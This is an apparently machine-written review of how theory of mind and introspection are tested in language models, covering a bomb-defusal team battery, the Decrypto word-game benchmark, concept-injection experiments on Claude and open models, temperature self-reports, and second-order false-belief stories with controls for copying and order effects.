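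Kowalyshyn and Scheutz describe both kinds of mismatch but count them together. They suggest judging models against the people who had only the dialogue, since expecting no errors would be unrealistic. This is sensible, but two students are too few for a reliable baseline. The students' unsupported beliefs rose from about 0.05 per utterance in the first three conversations to 0.35 in the last three, so a comparison based on only half of the conversations could have given quite different results.

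The video shows what was in front of the searcher, but not whether she noticed it or later remembered it, so even the video is only indirect evidence of what she believed. Asking people to think aloud helps, but the Minecraft searchers' reports were too incomplete to settle most cases.

The battery's annotators also saw more of the game than the agents did. Suppose Charlie inspects Bomb 2 in round 4 without telling anyone, and Alpha inspects it in round 7. The experimenters then ask Alpha whether Charlie knows the bomb's sequence. According to the full record, the answer is yes. But Alpha never saw Charlie's inspection or learned its result, so the best answer it can give is "not as far as I know". Annotators could avoid penalising Alpha for this answer by keeping two answer keys, one based on the full record and one based only on what Alpha had seen and read.

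A fair human baseline for the battery would have people play the bomb game through the same text descriptions and answer the same questions at the same points. They would also have to be limited to rereading two rounds, as the agents were, though they would still remember some of the earlier rounds. If people scored about 80% on the first-order questions under those conditions, GPT-4's 80.1% would look much better than it does against a perfect score.

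## Recognising one's own earlier false belief in a code game

Agents in the search-and-rescue battery report what they and their teammates know now, but not what they themselves believed before they learned the truth. Children are asked about that earlier belief in the sweets-tube task, just after they see the pencils. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, adapted the task for language models playing a word game. They scored the answers in two ways, one requiring a model only to recognise that it could not have known the truth, and the other requiring it to say exactly what it had wrongly thought.

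### One turn of the game

Decrypto is a board game about hints and codes. In the three-player version that Lupu and colleagues built, Alice and Bob are partners, and Eve tries to intercept their messages. The partners share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same for the whole game, for example star, jazz, thunder and plane.

On each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives one public hint for each digit. For this code she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob can match these to the keywords jazz, thunder and plane, which gives him the code. Eve has not seen the keywords, so she has a one-in-24 chance of guessing right on the first turn. Bob and Eve guess separately, and then everyone learns the code. Eve now knows that "Zeus" went with digit 3. If "lightning" later goes with the same digit, she can guess that keyword 3 has to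 do with storms.

The partners lose if Bob gets two codes wrong or Eve gets two right, and they win if they survive eight turns. Alice's hints must therefore be clear to Bob but obscure to Eve.

Playing well takes second-order inference. Lupu and colleagues show that the probability Bob should give to a code *m* after hearing the hints *u* is

*P*(Bob reads *m* from *u*) ∝ *L*^(λβ) × (1 − *E*)^(λε)

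*L* is the probability of the code given only the hints' meanings, and *E* is the probability that Eve would guess it. λ measures how rationally Alice chooses her hints, while β and ε measure how much a miscommunication or an interception would matter on that turn. For example, the hint "fusion" fits both star (nuclear fusion) and jazz (a style of music). If the earlier hints for jazz were all musical, Eve would probably connect "fusion" with them, so Alice would have avoided using it for jazz. Bob should therefore lean towards star, and to work this out he has to consider what Alice believes about Eve.

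Lupu and colleagues chose a word game partly because it requires few other abilities. Players don't need to remember who was in which room or picture a scene, both of which cause problems in written false-belief stories.

### Three prompts about the keywords

On every turn except the first, the experimenters give Eve three separate prompts:

- **Prompt A** asks her to name the four keywords.
- **Prompt B** reveals the keywords and asks what she thought they were before the reveal.
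- **Prompt C** also reveals them, and asks what a second interceptor would think they were before the reveal.

The record of past hints corresponds to the closed tube, and the keywords to the pencils. Lupu and colleagues compare answers A and B to measure representational change, the ability to recognise that one's belief about the world has changed although the world has not. They compare A and C to measure whether Eve can attribute a false belief to someone else. They keep only the turns on which answer A was wrong, because on the other turns Eve had no false belief to report.

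Eve gets a weak pass if her answer to B or C is anything other than the real keywords. She gets a strong pass only if that answer matches her answer to A.

Suppose the keywords are again star, jazz, thunder and plane, and Eve answers prompt A with "actor, music, storm, airport". Her answer to prompt B could then take several forms:

| Eve's answer to prompt B | Weak pass | Strong pass |
|---|---|---|
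| star, jazz, thunder, plane | No | No |
| star, jazz, thunder, airport | Yes | No |
| actor, song, storm, airport | Yes | No |
| actor, music, storm, airport | Yes | Yes |

The answer in the top row is equivalent to a three-year-old answering "pencils". In the second row, Eve copies three words from the reveal but still passes the weak test under the published definition. The third answer nearly matches what she said before, but it gets no more credit than the second.

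The weak pass requires little more than ignorance attribution. Eve can apply the access rule to herself and reason that nobody had told her the keywords, so she did not know them and should name other words. An Eve who always answered "cat, dog, fish, bird" would pass every time. A true-belief control would detect this, and the experiment could have included one by using the turns where Eve had guessed all four keywords correctly. On those turns, the right answer to prompt B is the real keywords. The experimenters discarded these turns, which may have been too rare to use, since naming four exact words from a few hints is hard.

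### Predicting what Eve will guess

After Alice has given her hints, the experimenters test her perspective-taking by asking her to predict Eve's guess. Lupu and colleagues based this test on Piaget's three-mountain problem, in which a child looks at a model landscape and works out how it looks from another position. They record how often Alice's prediction is right and how often she predicts that Eve will find the correct code.

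An Alice who predicts on nearly every turn that Eve will break the code seems to be making two mistakes. The code is obvious to Alice because she has the keywords, and she appears to assume that Eve has them too. And if she really expects Eve to succeed, she should have chosen different hints.

The clearest evidence comes from the first turn, when Eve can only guess at random. In one game the keywords were hill, library, material and marriage, and the code was 1-4-3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the hints "slope", "ceremony" and "fabric". When asked to predict Eve's guess, it first wrongly listed all four keywords among the things Eve knew, then predicted 1-4-3. OpenAI's o1 made the same mistake. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reasoned in a more roundabout way but concluded that Eve's guess would probably be random, and picked 2-3-4.

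Lupu and colleagues then told o1 explicitly that Eve did not know the keywords. In the printed answer, o1 repeated this fact but again predicted 1-4-3. It supposed that Eve would think of a hill, a marriage and a material anyway, and converted these into digits "in some consistent numbering system". Even if Eve had guessed those three words, she could not have known their numbers.

On later turns, a prediction of success is harder to interpret. Eve broke the code on about 52% of turns. Whenever she has a better-than-even chance, the correct code is her most likely guess, so an Alice who understands her perfectly should predict that guess. Such an Alice could predict success on far more than 52% of turns without being wrong about what Eve knows. Asking Alice for the probability that Eve will succeed would remove this ambiguity.

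The accuracy of Alice's predictions can also mislead. She would be right on about 52% of turns if she always predicted the true code. If she correctly expects Eve to fail, she must still guess which wrong code Eve will choose, out of 23 on the first turn. This probably helps explain why Llama's predictions were less accurate than the other models', although it was the only model that did not expect Eve to succeed nearly every time.

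### Scores on the three tests

Lupu and colleagues gave the three tests to Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, o1 at high reasoning effort, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Most scored high on the weak versions of prompts B and C, and Llama did slightly better than the others. None scored above 10% on the strong versions. In the perspective-taking test, every model except Llama predicted that Eve would break the code on nearly every turn. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores are poor evidence about current models.

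The abstract describes reasoning models as "significantly worse" at these tasks than older models, but the results support a narrower claim. Llama's lead on the weak versions was slight, and all the models did badly on the strong ones, so the decline appears mainly in perspective taking. It also depends on a single older model. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model and first came out two months before Llama 3.1, yet it predicted that Eve would succeed, as the reasoning models did.

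Lupu and colleagues offer a tentative explanation, which they did not test. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards a model for always giving a definite answer. A model trained this way might be reluctant to conclude that Eve can only guess at random. This could be part of the cause in o1 and Claude, but it doesn't obviously explain GPT-4o.

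The reasoning models were not worse at the game itself. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games between pairs of people and a Llama 3.1 70B interceptor, then replayed them with a model in place of either Eve or Bob. The hints stayed as the human Alice had given them, so she could not adapt to a new partner. The counts below are totals over the ten games, averaged over three runs for the models:

| Player | Codes broken as Eve | Codes missed as Bob | Games won as Bob |
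|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 11 | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 14.0 | 12.7 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0 | 18.7 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 17.3 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.3 | 18.7 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 10.7 | 19.7 | 0% |

Claude came closest to the human Bobs, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude were the best interceptors. Llama, which did best on the theory-of-mind questions, was the weakest interceptor in this table. Ten games are too few to rank the models closely, but they give no sign that reasoning training made models worse players. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) blurs the distinction between playing the game and answering the theory-of-mind questions by describing the benchmark as a word-guessing game and then reporting that reasoning models do worse on it.

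The abstract of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the finding about reasoning models. The lay summary compares the models' gaps to those of children under five. The comparison fits the perspective-taking failures, in which a model assumes that Eve knows what it knows. It fits the sweets-box results less well, because most models passed the weak test, which a model answering like most three-year-olds would fail.

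GPT-5 outperformed people in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, which also makes a general decline among reasoning models unlikely. But the tasks in that study include no questions about the player's own earlier beliefs, so they do not explain the scores on prompt B.

### Whether the strong pass measures self-knowledge

The experimenters run the three prompts independently and remove the prompts and answers from the context that Eve carries into later turns. When she reads "what did you think the keywords were?", she therefore has no record of prompt A or her answer to it.

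The child has an earlier belief and an earlier answer to remember, whereas Eve has to work out what she would have said if someone had asked. Lupu and colleagues partly recognise this, writing that a strong pass probably needs either a stable representation of the keywords or "strong counterfactual reasoning".

Eve's context still contains her previous guesses at the codes and the reasoning she wrote out for them. In one printed game, an Eve played by Llama 3.1 8B connected keyword 4 with furniture and keyword 2 with investigation or study, themes that each fit many words. If Eve had only these themes in mind, prompt A makes her choose a word she had not settled on, and prompt B then asks her to make the same choice again.

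The sweets tube avoids this difficulty because almost anyone who looks at it will say "Smarties", so a child who had forgotten her first answer could recover it from the label. A list of hints narrows down the words much less. If Eve reproduced each of her four words independently with probability *r*, she would match the whole list with probability *r*⁴. A strong-pass rate of 10% would then correspond to *r* ≈ 0.56, so Eve could repeat more than half of her words on average and still fail nine times in ten. People might also do poorly if they had to reconstruct a guess they could not remember making, but Lupu and colleagues report no human scores on these questions.

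Setting the temperature to zero, as the experimenters did wherever a model allowed it, does not solve the problem. It makes a model's answers to the same prompt nearly repeatable, but prompts A and B are different texts. Two runs of one model can also disagree in the main games, which used a higher temperature. Playing Alice, Llama 3.1 8B gave "biology" as a hint for "cell", but another copy of the model, playing Bob, took it to mean "mother". Overall, models coordinated no better with copies of themselves than with other models.

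*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models* raises a related objection to such tests in general. Psychologists can assume that a person reasons in much the same way from one question to the next, but language models often do not. A mismatch between Eve's answers to A and B could therefore mean that she misjudged her earlier belief, or that she made two different guesses.

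To separate these explanations, the experimenters could reword prompt A without revealing the keywords and measure how often the new answer matches the original. If these matched 80% of the time, while the answer to B matched the answer to A only 10% of the time, the reveal would be causing the mismatches, and Eve would be failing much as young children do. If they matched only 12% of the time, inconsistent guessing would explain almost all of the low strong-pass rate. Lupu and colleagues did test 625 combinations of prompts, but only to see whether the wording changed how long games lasted.

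Comparing prompts B and C could also help show whether a model has special access to its own beliefs. The second interceptor has the same hints as Eve, and the strong test marks both answers against Eve's own answer to A, so a model with such access should match A more often when the question is about itself. Every score is at or below 10%, which leaves little room for such a difference to appear. The strong test is also oddly strict on prompt C, since another interceptor could sensibly guess "song" where Eve guessed "music", and a model that predicted this would fail.

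Leaving answer A in Eve's context would make the test more like the child's, because she would then have an earlier answer to report. But she could also pass by copying that answer from the text, which would not require strict introspection. Strict introspection means giving a report that depends on the model's internal state and could not be obtained from the text alone.

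## Introspection tested by altering a model's internal state

A language model's statement about itself could come from the text in front of it, from its training data, or from its current internal state. To find out whether the internal state matters, an experimenter can change it while keeping the text the same. If the model's report then changes, the text cannot be the reason. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with the company's Claude models. His experiments have become central to a dispute about what should count as introspection in a language model.

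### Four criteria, and the question about Bomb 2

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true.
- **Grounding.** The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it may simply have learned to say so in training.
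- **Internality.** The influence must stay inside the model. A model that keeps writing about the sea may read its own sentences and conclude that something is pushing it towards the subject, but any other reader could conclude the same.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must register the state as its own before or while describing it. Suppose an experimenter makes a model inclined to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. It may start with "I am thinking about", a natural way to begin, and then add "love" only because that word comes out next.

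In the search-and-rescue battery, the experimenters might ask Alpha, "Do you know the sequence of bomb 2?" just after it inspects the bomb. The sequence is in Alpha's prompt, and Alpha correctly says yes.

| Criterion | Does Alpha's answer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes |
| Grounding | Not shown: nobody altered Alpha's internal state, and an agent that always claimed to know would give the same answer |
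| Internality | Not shown: Alpha may be reading the sequence from a summary it wrote earlier |
| Metacognitive representation | Not shown: Alpha can find the sequence and say yes without representing the fact that it knows it |

Deleting the sequence from the prompt would probably change Alpha's answer, but that would show only that the answer depends on the text. The high introspection scores in the battery are therefore evidence only that the reports are accurate.

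Internality, as Lindsey words it, concerns text that the model itself wrote, so it does not quite cover the case where Alpha reads the sequence in the game's feedback instead of its own summary. Reading either source does not count as strict introspection, because another model could read it too.

### How concept injection works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can record these lists and treat them as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, in which a concept corresponds roughly to a direction. Lindsey's method, concept injection, has three steps:

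1. **Extract a direction.** To get one for "dust", the experimenter asks the model "Tell me about dust" and records the activations at one layer just before it replies. Subtracting the average for other words leaves mostly what is specific to dust: *v* = *h*(dust) − average *h*(other words).
2. **Add it during an unrelated prompt.** The prompt explains that a researcher may inject thoughts into the model and asks whether it detects one. While the model reads the question and answers, the experimenter replaces its activations *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength.
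3. **Compare the answers.** On control trials the prompt is the same, but the experimenter adds nothing.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. An answer succeeded if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition is meant to exclude cases where a model detects the injection by reading its own output. This may have happened in one trial, where Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" while describing its normal state, and then reversed its answer.

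The yes-or-no question is meant to test for metacognitive representation. A tendency to say "dust" does not by itself produce the answer "yes", so the model seems to need a further step to recognise that something is unusual. Lindsey accepts that this evidence is indirect and that he has not identified such a representation.

### How often Claude noticed

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the alteration was made at the best strength and at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well. The other models did worse, and their scores were not strongly related to their general ability.

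None of the nine models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the underlying false-alarm rate is unlikely to be above about 3%, so guessing alone does not explain the 20% detection rate. However, some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised many false alarms, and models trained only to predict text never did better on injection trials than on controls.

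Lindsey also tested several simpler explanations on Opus 4.1:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injection makes the model say yes to anything | Inject during unrelated questions that it normally answers with no | No more yes answers |
| The model claims a detection so that it can talk about the concept | Invite it to talk about any concept if it detects nothing | Still 18% success in 50 trials |
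| Any disturbance of the same size would do | Inject random directions | Detection only at a much greater strength, in 9 of 100 trials |

With random directions, the words the model claimed to notice followed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects it made them up. The model may have detected that something was wrong without being able to tell what. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

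Another experiment comes closer to asking a model about an earlier state of mind, as the code game did. The model reads a sentence and is asked what word comes to mind, but the experimenter fills in the answer, such as "bread", and then asks whether the model meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. It did so less often when the experimenter had injected the direction for "bread" while the model read the sentence, and it then invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the direction after the word appeared did not have this effect.

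The visible text was the same either way, so the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations. But the model had never chosen the word, which shows that a grounded report can still be wrong about what happened. Alpha's "yes" about Bomb 2, by contrast, may be right without being grounded.

### Finding the altered token

A judge has to interpret a free-form answer and may misread it. To avoid this, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed a model ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the altered token or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the answer from text it had already written.

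They tried six sets of labels, such as digits and letters in normal or shuffled order. The control with random directions used only digits in normal order, so the table gives the matching concept score beside it:

| Model | Correct label, all six sets | Correct "none", all six sets | Correct label, ordered digits | Random direction, ordered digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 48.3% | 0.8% |
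| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

Guessing at random among the ten labels would give 10%. The averages don't show some bad failures, especially Llama's. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of the prompts without an injection.

In another control, Zou and colleagues put the concept word itself in the list and injected nothing. The models picked it out between 1% and 11% of the time, so an unexpected word alone does not explain the results.

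Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that produce the report. Attention heads are components that carry information between token positions. A group of 32 heads, about 3–4% of the heads in each model, influenced whether the model reported a change at all. The researchers call these gate heads. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, helped select the position.

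To separate the roles of the gate heads and router heads, they ran the model without an injection but replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The model named the position from the router heads' injection in 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' injection in 3–5%. In another test, they restored the gate heads' normal outputs during an injection. The model then answered "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the injection's location.

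A model can therefore contain information about the change that doesn't reach its answer. Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, because the change does not translate directly into a label. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by a team that includes Lindsey, describes a similar process in which an injected concept activates features in early layers, and these suppress later features that would otherwise promote the answer "No".

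The controls are less decisive than they look. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts and kept the 300 concepts that the models located most accurately, but they did not select the random directions in the same way. Some of the large gap in results between concepts and random directions may come from this selection. For Llama and Gemma, they also made the injection at the first layer, and it was five or six times as large as the original activations. A change that early and that large is close to giving the model a corrupted input, which the model could be detecting without monitoring any later stage of its own processing.

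### Whether noticing something odd is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that experiments that alter a model's internal state have not established introspection in the strong sense, which they say requires two conditions. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal states in a way the input alone could not explain. Second, the report must come from second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as that one of them is abnormal.

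Concept injection meets the first condition by design, but Singh and colleagues' objection concerns the second. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the model's answers cannot show which one it is detecting. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations directly. Four openly available models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two.

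This is good evidence that those models cannot tell where an unusual state came from. It is weaker evidence that they cannot detect the state, since a person can notice an odd thought and be wrong about its cause. Singh and colleagues could not test Opus 4.1's activations because only Anthropic has access to them.

They also make a more basic objection, that a model could detect a change in its internal state without introspecting. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its output would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but few people would say that the program was monitoring its own thoughts. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" should mean, so better detection scores alone would not resolve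 it.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues about models' beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models evidence against something they had learned, for example that the capital of France is Rome, not Paris. They used the models' activations to measure how strongly each answer dominated and divided the results into three levels. They then showed each model 30 examples and asked it to predict the level. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42–54% of the time, depending on the measure.

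A simple classifier that received only the model's initial encodings of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50–57% and outscored the models in all four comparisons. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from more examples. Still, its scores show that the question contained enough information to produce the models' scores, much as Alpha's prompt contains the bomb's sequence.

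### Computation shared by a decision and a report about it

Another test of grounding is whether a model uses the same internal machinery to make a decision and to describe how it made it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character might choose between hotels according to weights for room size, noise and three other attributes. The model saw which options were correct but was never shown the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

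The model learned to choose according to the intended weights before it learned to report the weights it was using. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reported weights correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

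Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, training each pair on a new character. Both models in each pair chose well, but the one that started from the early version reported its weights badly, while the one that started from the later version reported them well. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference.

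They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the training's effect. This is more direct evidence of a shared cause than the similarity scores are.

The method distinguishes groups better than individual models, because the groups' scores overlap. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose description is true but does not come from the process it describes. Every accurate reporter in the main comparison started from the later version, so some other effect of longer training could have contributed to the difference.

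The same test could mislead in the bomb game. Alpha might use much of the same internal processing to choose a cutter for Bomb 2 and to say that it knows the sequence, simply because both tasks involve reading the same line of its prompt. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the characters' weights out of the text.

### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two, even if that process runs through the text. This definition fits accounts of human introspection in which people understand their own minds much as they understand other people's. The finding that young children report their own past false beliefs no better than someone else's is at least compatible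 with such accounts.

Comșa and Shanahan's definition still excludes many self-reports. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times. They attribute this to imitation of human writers.

Comșa and Shanahan do accept a second example, about sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They asked Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high one, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". They consider this a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature affected the sentence that led to the report. They offer it as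 an illustration and did not measure how often Gemini was right.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The paper gives the comparison of a man who is shown a thermometer reading taken while he slept. He can correctly say that he has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

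Two studies tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the models wrote a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or one with neither instruction, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Their reports were based on the sentence's style, which the prompt had largely determined.

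The second study tested for privileged access, using sentences from the lowest and highest temperatures in three conditions:

| Condition | Who judges the temperature? |
|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The model that wrote the sentence, in the same response |
| Within-model prediction | The same model, shown the prompt's details and the sentence afterwards |
| Across-model prediction | A different model, shown the same information |

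The models' accuracy was no better than chance, whether they reflected on their own sentences or judged sentences afterwards. Self-reflection was also no more accurate than prediction by another model, although a model with privileged access to its own internal state should do best in the self-reflection condition.

This result is strong evidence that these models' temperature reports are unreliable, but weaker evidence about introspection in general. As Comșa and Shanahan point out, a model has no direct access to its temperature, so temperature reports are unlikely to show privileged access. The comparison also put self-reflection at a disadvantage, because a model writing at a high temperature had to judge at that temperature too, while the later judgements all used a temperature of zero.

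### What would settle the dispute

Comșa and Shanahan treat a causal chain from a model's internal state to an accurate report as the decisive evidence of introspection, whether the chain runs through visible text or hidden reasoning. A model that correctly judged its sampling temperature across many styles of writing would qualify. But they are wary of reports about earlier turns of a conversation, because any model could be given another model's history and answer as if it had taken part from the start. Alpha's answer about Bomb 2 could therefore be doubtful as introspection even under their definition.

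Song and colleagues' definition requires a model to have an advantage over an outsider in learning about its own state. For instance, it might read its temperature from internal information that an outsider could get only through computationally intensive probing. Lindsey prefers this definition to Comșa and Shanahan's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence on such privileged access as mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. But in an earlier experiment, Song and others found that models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

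Lindsey would call Binder's result self-modelling because it concerns what the model would do, not its current state. Singh and colleagues accept the result as privileged access but not as second-order computation, since the model might just simulate its own response. They want experiments in which a model that monitors its state would answer differently from one that only reacts to it, along with evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the network.

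Some internal states are much easier to check. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts such as which of their specialised subnetworks was most active for a given word. One such model has 256 of these subnetworks at each layer, and the conversation does not reveal which was most active, but an experimenter can look it up. Geiping distinguishes this ability from introspection. Song and colleagues would also allow for excluding states as low-level as the value of a single neuron, so they would not necessarily count a correct report of this kind as introspection.

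The battery could easily include an outsider test, in which the experimenters give Alpha's entire prompt to a different model and ask it whether Alpha knows the sequence of Bomb 2. If that model were right as often as Alpha, the battery would provide no evidence that Alpha had privileged access to its own knowledge.

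## Second-order false belief with copying and position ruled out

A model can often correctly answer a question about what Anna thinks Ben believes without considering Anna. It may name the place that the text mentions first or last, or it may copy from the story. If the story contains "Ben thinks the cup is blue" and the question ends with "Ben thinks the cup is", then "blue" is an obvious continuation for a model trained to predict text.

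Position is a particular problem in false-belief stories because narrators usually tell events in the order they happened. Sally's basket comes before Anne's box, so a model that always names the first place mentioned will pass. The same rule also answers most second-order questions correctly, since they usually depend on outdated information too.

### The cup and the order gap

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) designed a second-order question to block these shortcuts. The model reads two sentences in random order. In one, Ben thinks the cup is blue, and in the other, Anna knows it is red. The model then completes "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is…". The right answer is "blue", and a model that answers "red" has reported the true colour.

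A model with 3 billion parameters (3B) scored 94% when the text mentioned only one colour, so it could answer correctly by copying. When the text mentioned both colours, it scored 28%, below the 50% expected from choosing between them at random. It tended to give the true colour, much as the youngest children point to where the object really is.

Random order alone doesn't reveal whether a model is guessing by position. A model that always names the last colour will score 50%, like one that picks at random. Steele and colleagues therefore also report the order gap, the difference in accuracy between the two orders. Always naming the last colour gives a gap of 100 points, because the model is right every time in one order and never in the other. Random picking gives a gap of about zero, and so does perfect tracking, so the gap is only informative alongside the accuracy. If the two orders are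 equally common, average accuracy *A* and order gap *G* together give the accuracy in each order:

*A* + *G*/2 and *A* − *G*/2

### Size, tuning and a second story

Steele and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. They used 200 items for each open model and 60 for each model they reached through a company's online service. They then tried a second story, in which one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, another character moves it, and the model must say where the second character thinks the first believes the object is. For this story, they randomised the order in which the text mentions the two places.

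| Model | Cup | Change of location |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, up to 32B | fail at every size | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 9% | not reported |
| Instruction-tuned, 1B and 3B | fail | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 94% | 97% (order gap 7 points) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 88% | 57–65% (order gap 60–70 points) |
| GPT-4o and tuned models of 70B and 72B | 100% | 100% |

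The order gap shows that Llama was mostly answering by position. Together with its scores of 57–65%, the gap implies that Llama was right about nine times in ten when the places came in one order and about three times in ten when they came in the other. The scores alone could be mistaken for weak tracking. The same model had looked competent on the cup question.

The jump from 9% to 94% in Qwen2.5 7B is harder to interpret. Four worked examples raised the base version's score only to 11%. But when the prompt told the 7B and 14B base models to work out Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of that belief, they scored 99% and 100%. Steele and colleagues conclude that base models can combine the two steps but don't do so unprompted. Both steps have the same answer, though, so a simpler explanation is that the models worked out "blue" for Ben and repeated it for Anna.

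The main weakness of the design is that a model can ignore the words "Anna thinks", answer the first-order question, and be right every time, because Ben really does think the cup is blue. The closing words of the question also still match the sentence about Ben, wherever that sentence appears, so a model could copy the answer from it. The base models' low scores show that this copying isn't automatic, but they don't show that the tuned models avoid it.

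The cup item also gives Anna no evidence about what Ben thinks. She knows the cup is red and might reasonably suppose that he knows too, in which case "red" would be a sensible answer. The change-of-location story fixes this, because the second character moved the object after the first had left. The other problem remains, since the first character's actual belief is still the right answer.

### What the internal analysis adds

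Steele and colleagues also copied a small part of a model's activations, which they call a slot, from an item about one colour into an item about another, and the answer changed to the first colour. The same kind of intervention changes answers about reality almost as strongly, so the slot holds the colour but doesn't mark it as a belief. A separate part, which they call a router, acts at the end of the question and determines whether the model answers with the belief or the reality.

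In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, the slot for first-order answers also controlled second-order ones. This is weak evidence about nested beliefs, because the slot also controls answers about reality. A three-colour test is more informative because its nested belief differs from the first-order one. In the base Qwen2.5 14B, the nested belief had its own router, and swapping it with the first-order router had no effect in either direction, so this model did process the two questions differently. The finding comes from one model, and Steele and colleagues describe all their second-order results as preliminary.

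### A character who cannot be mistaken

Random ordering does not rule out another shortcut. A model may have learned that stories mention what somebody "thinks" mainly when that person is wrong, and so choose the outdated place whenever the word appears. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested for something close to this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* by asking about the character who had moved the object.

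In one story used by Rivière and colleagues, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In the usual test, the last sentence is about David. They changed the name to Marta, who must know where the wine is because she moved it herself. They used 192 passages, varying whether David saw the move, whether the last sentence said that the character "thinks" the wine is somewhere or goes to get it, and the order in which the places appeared.

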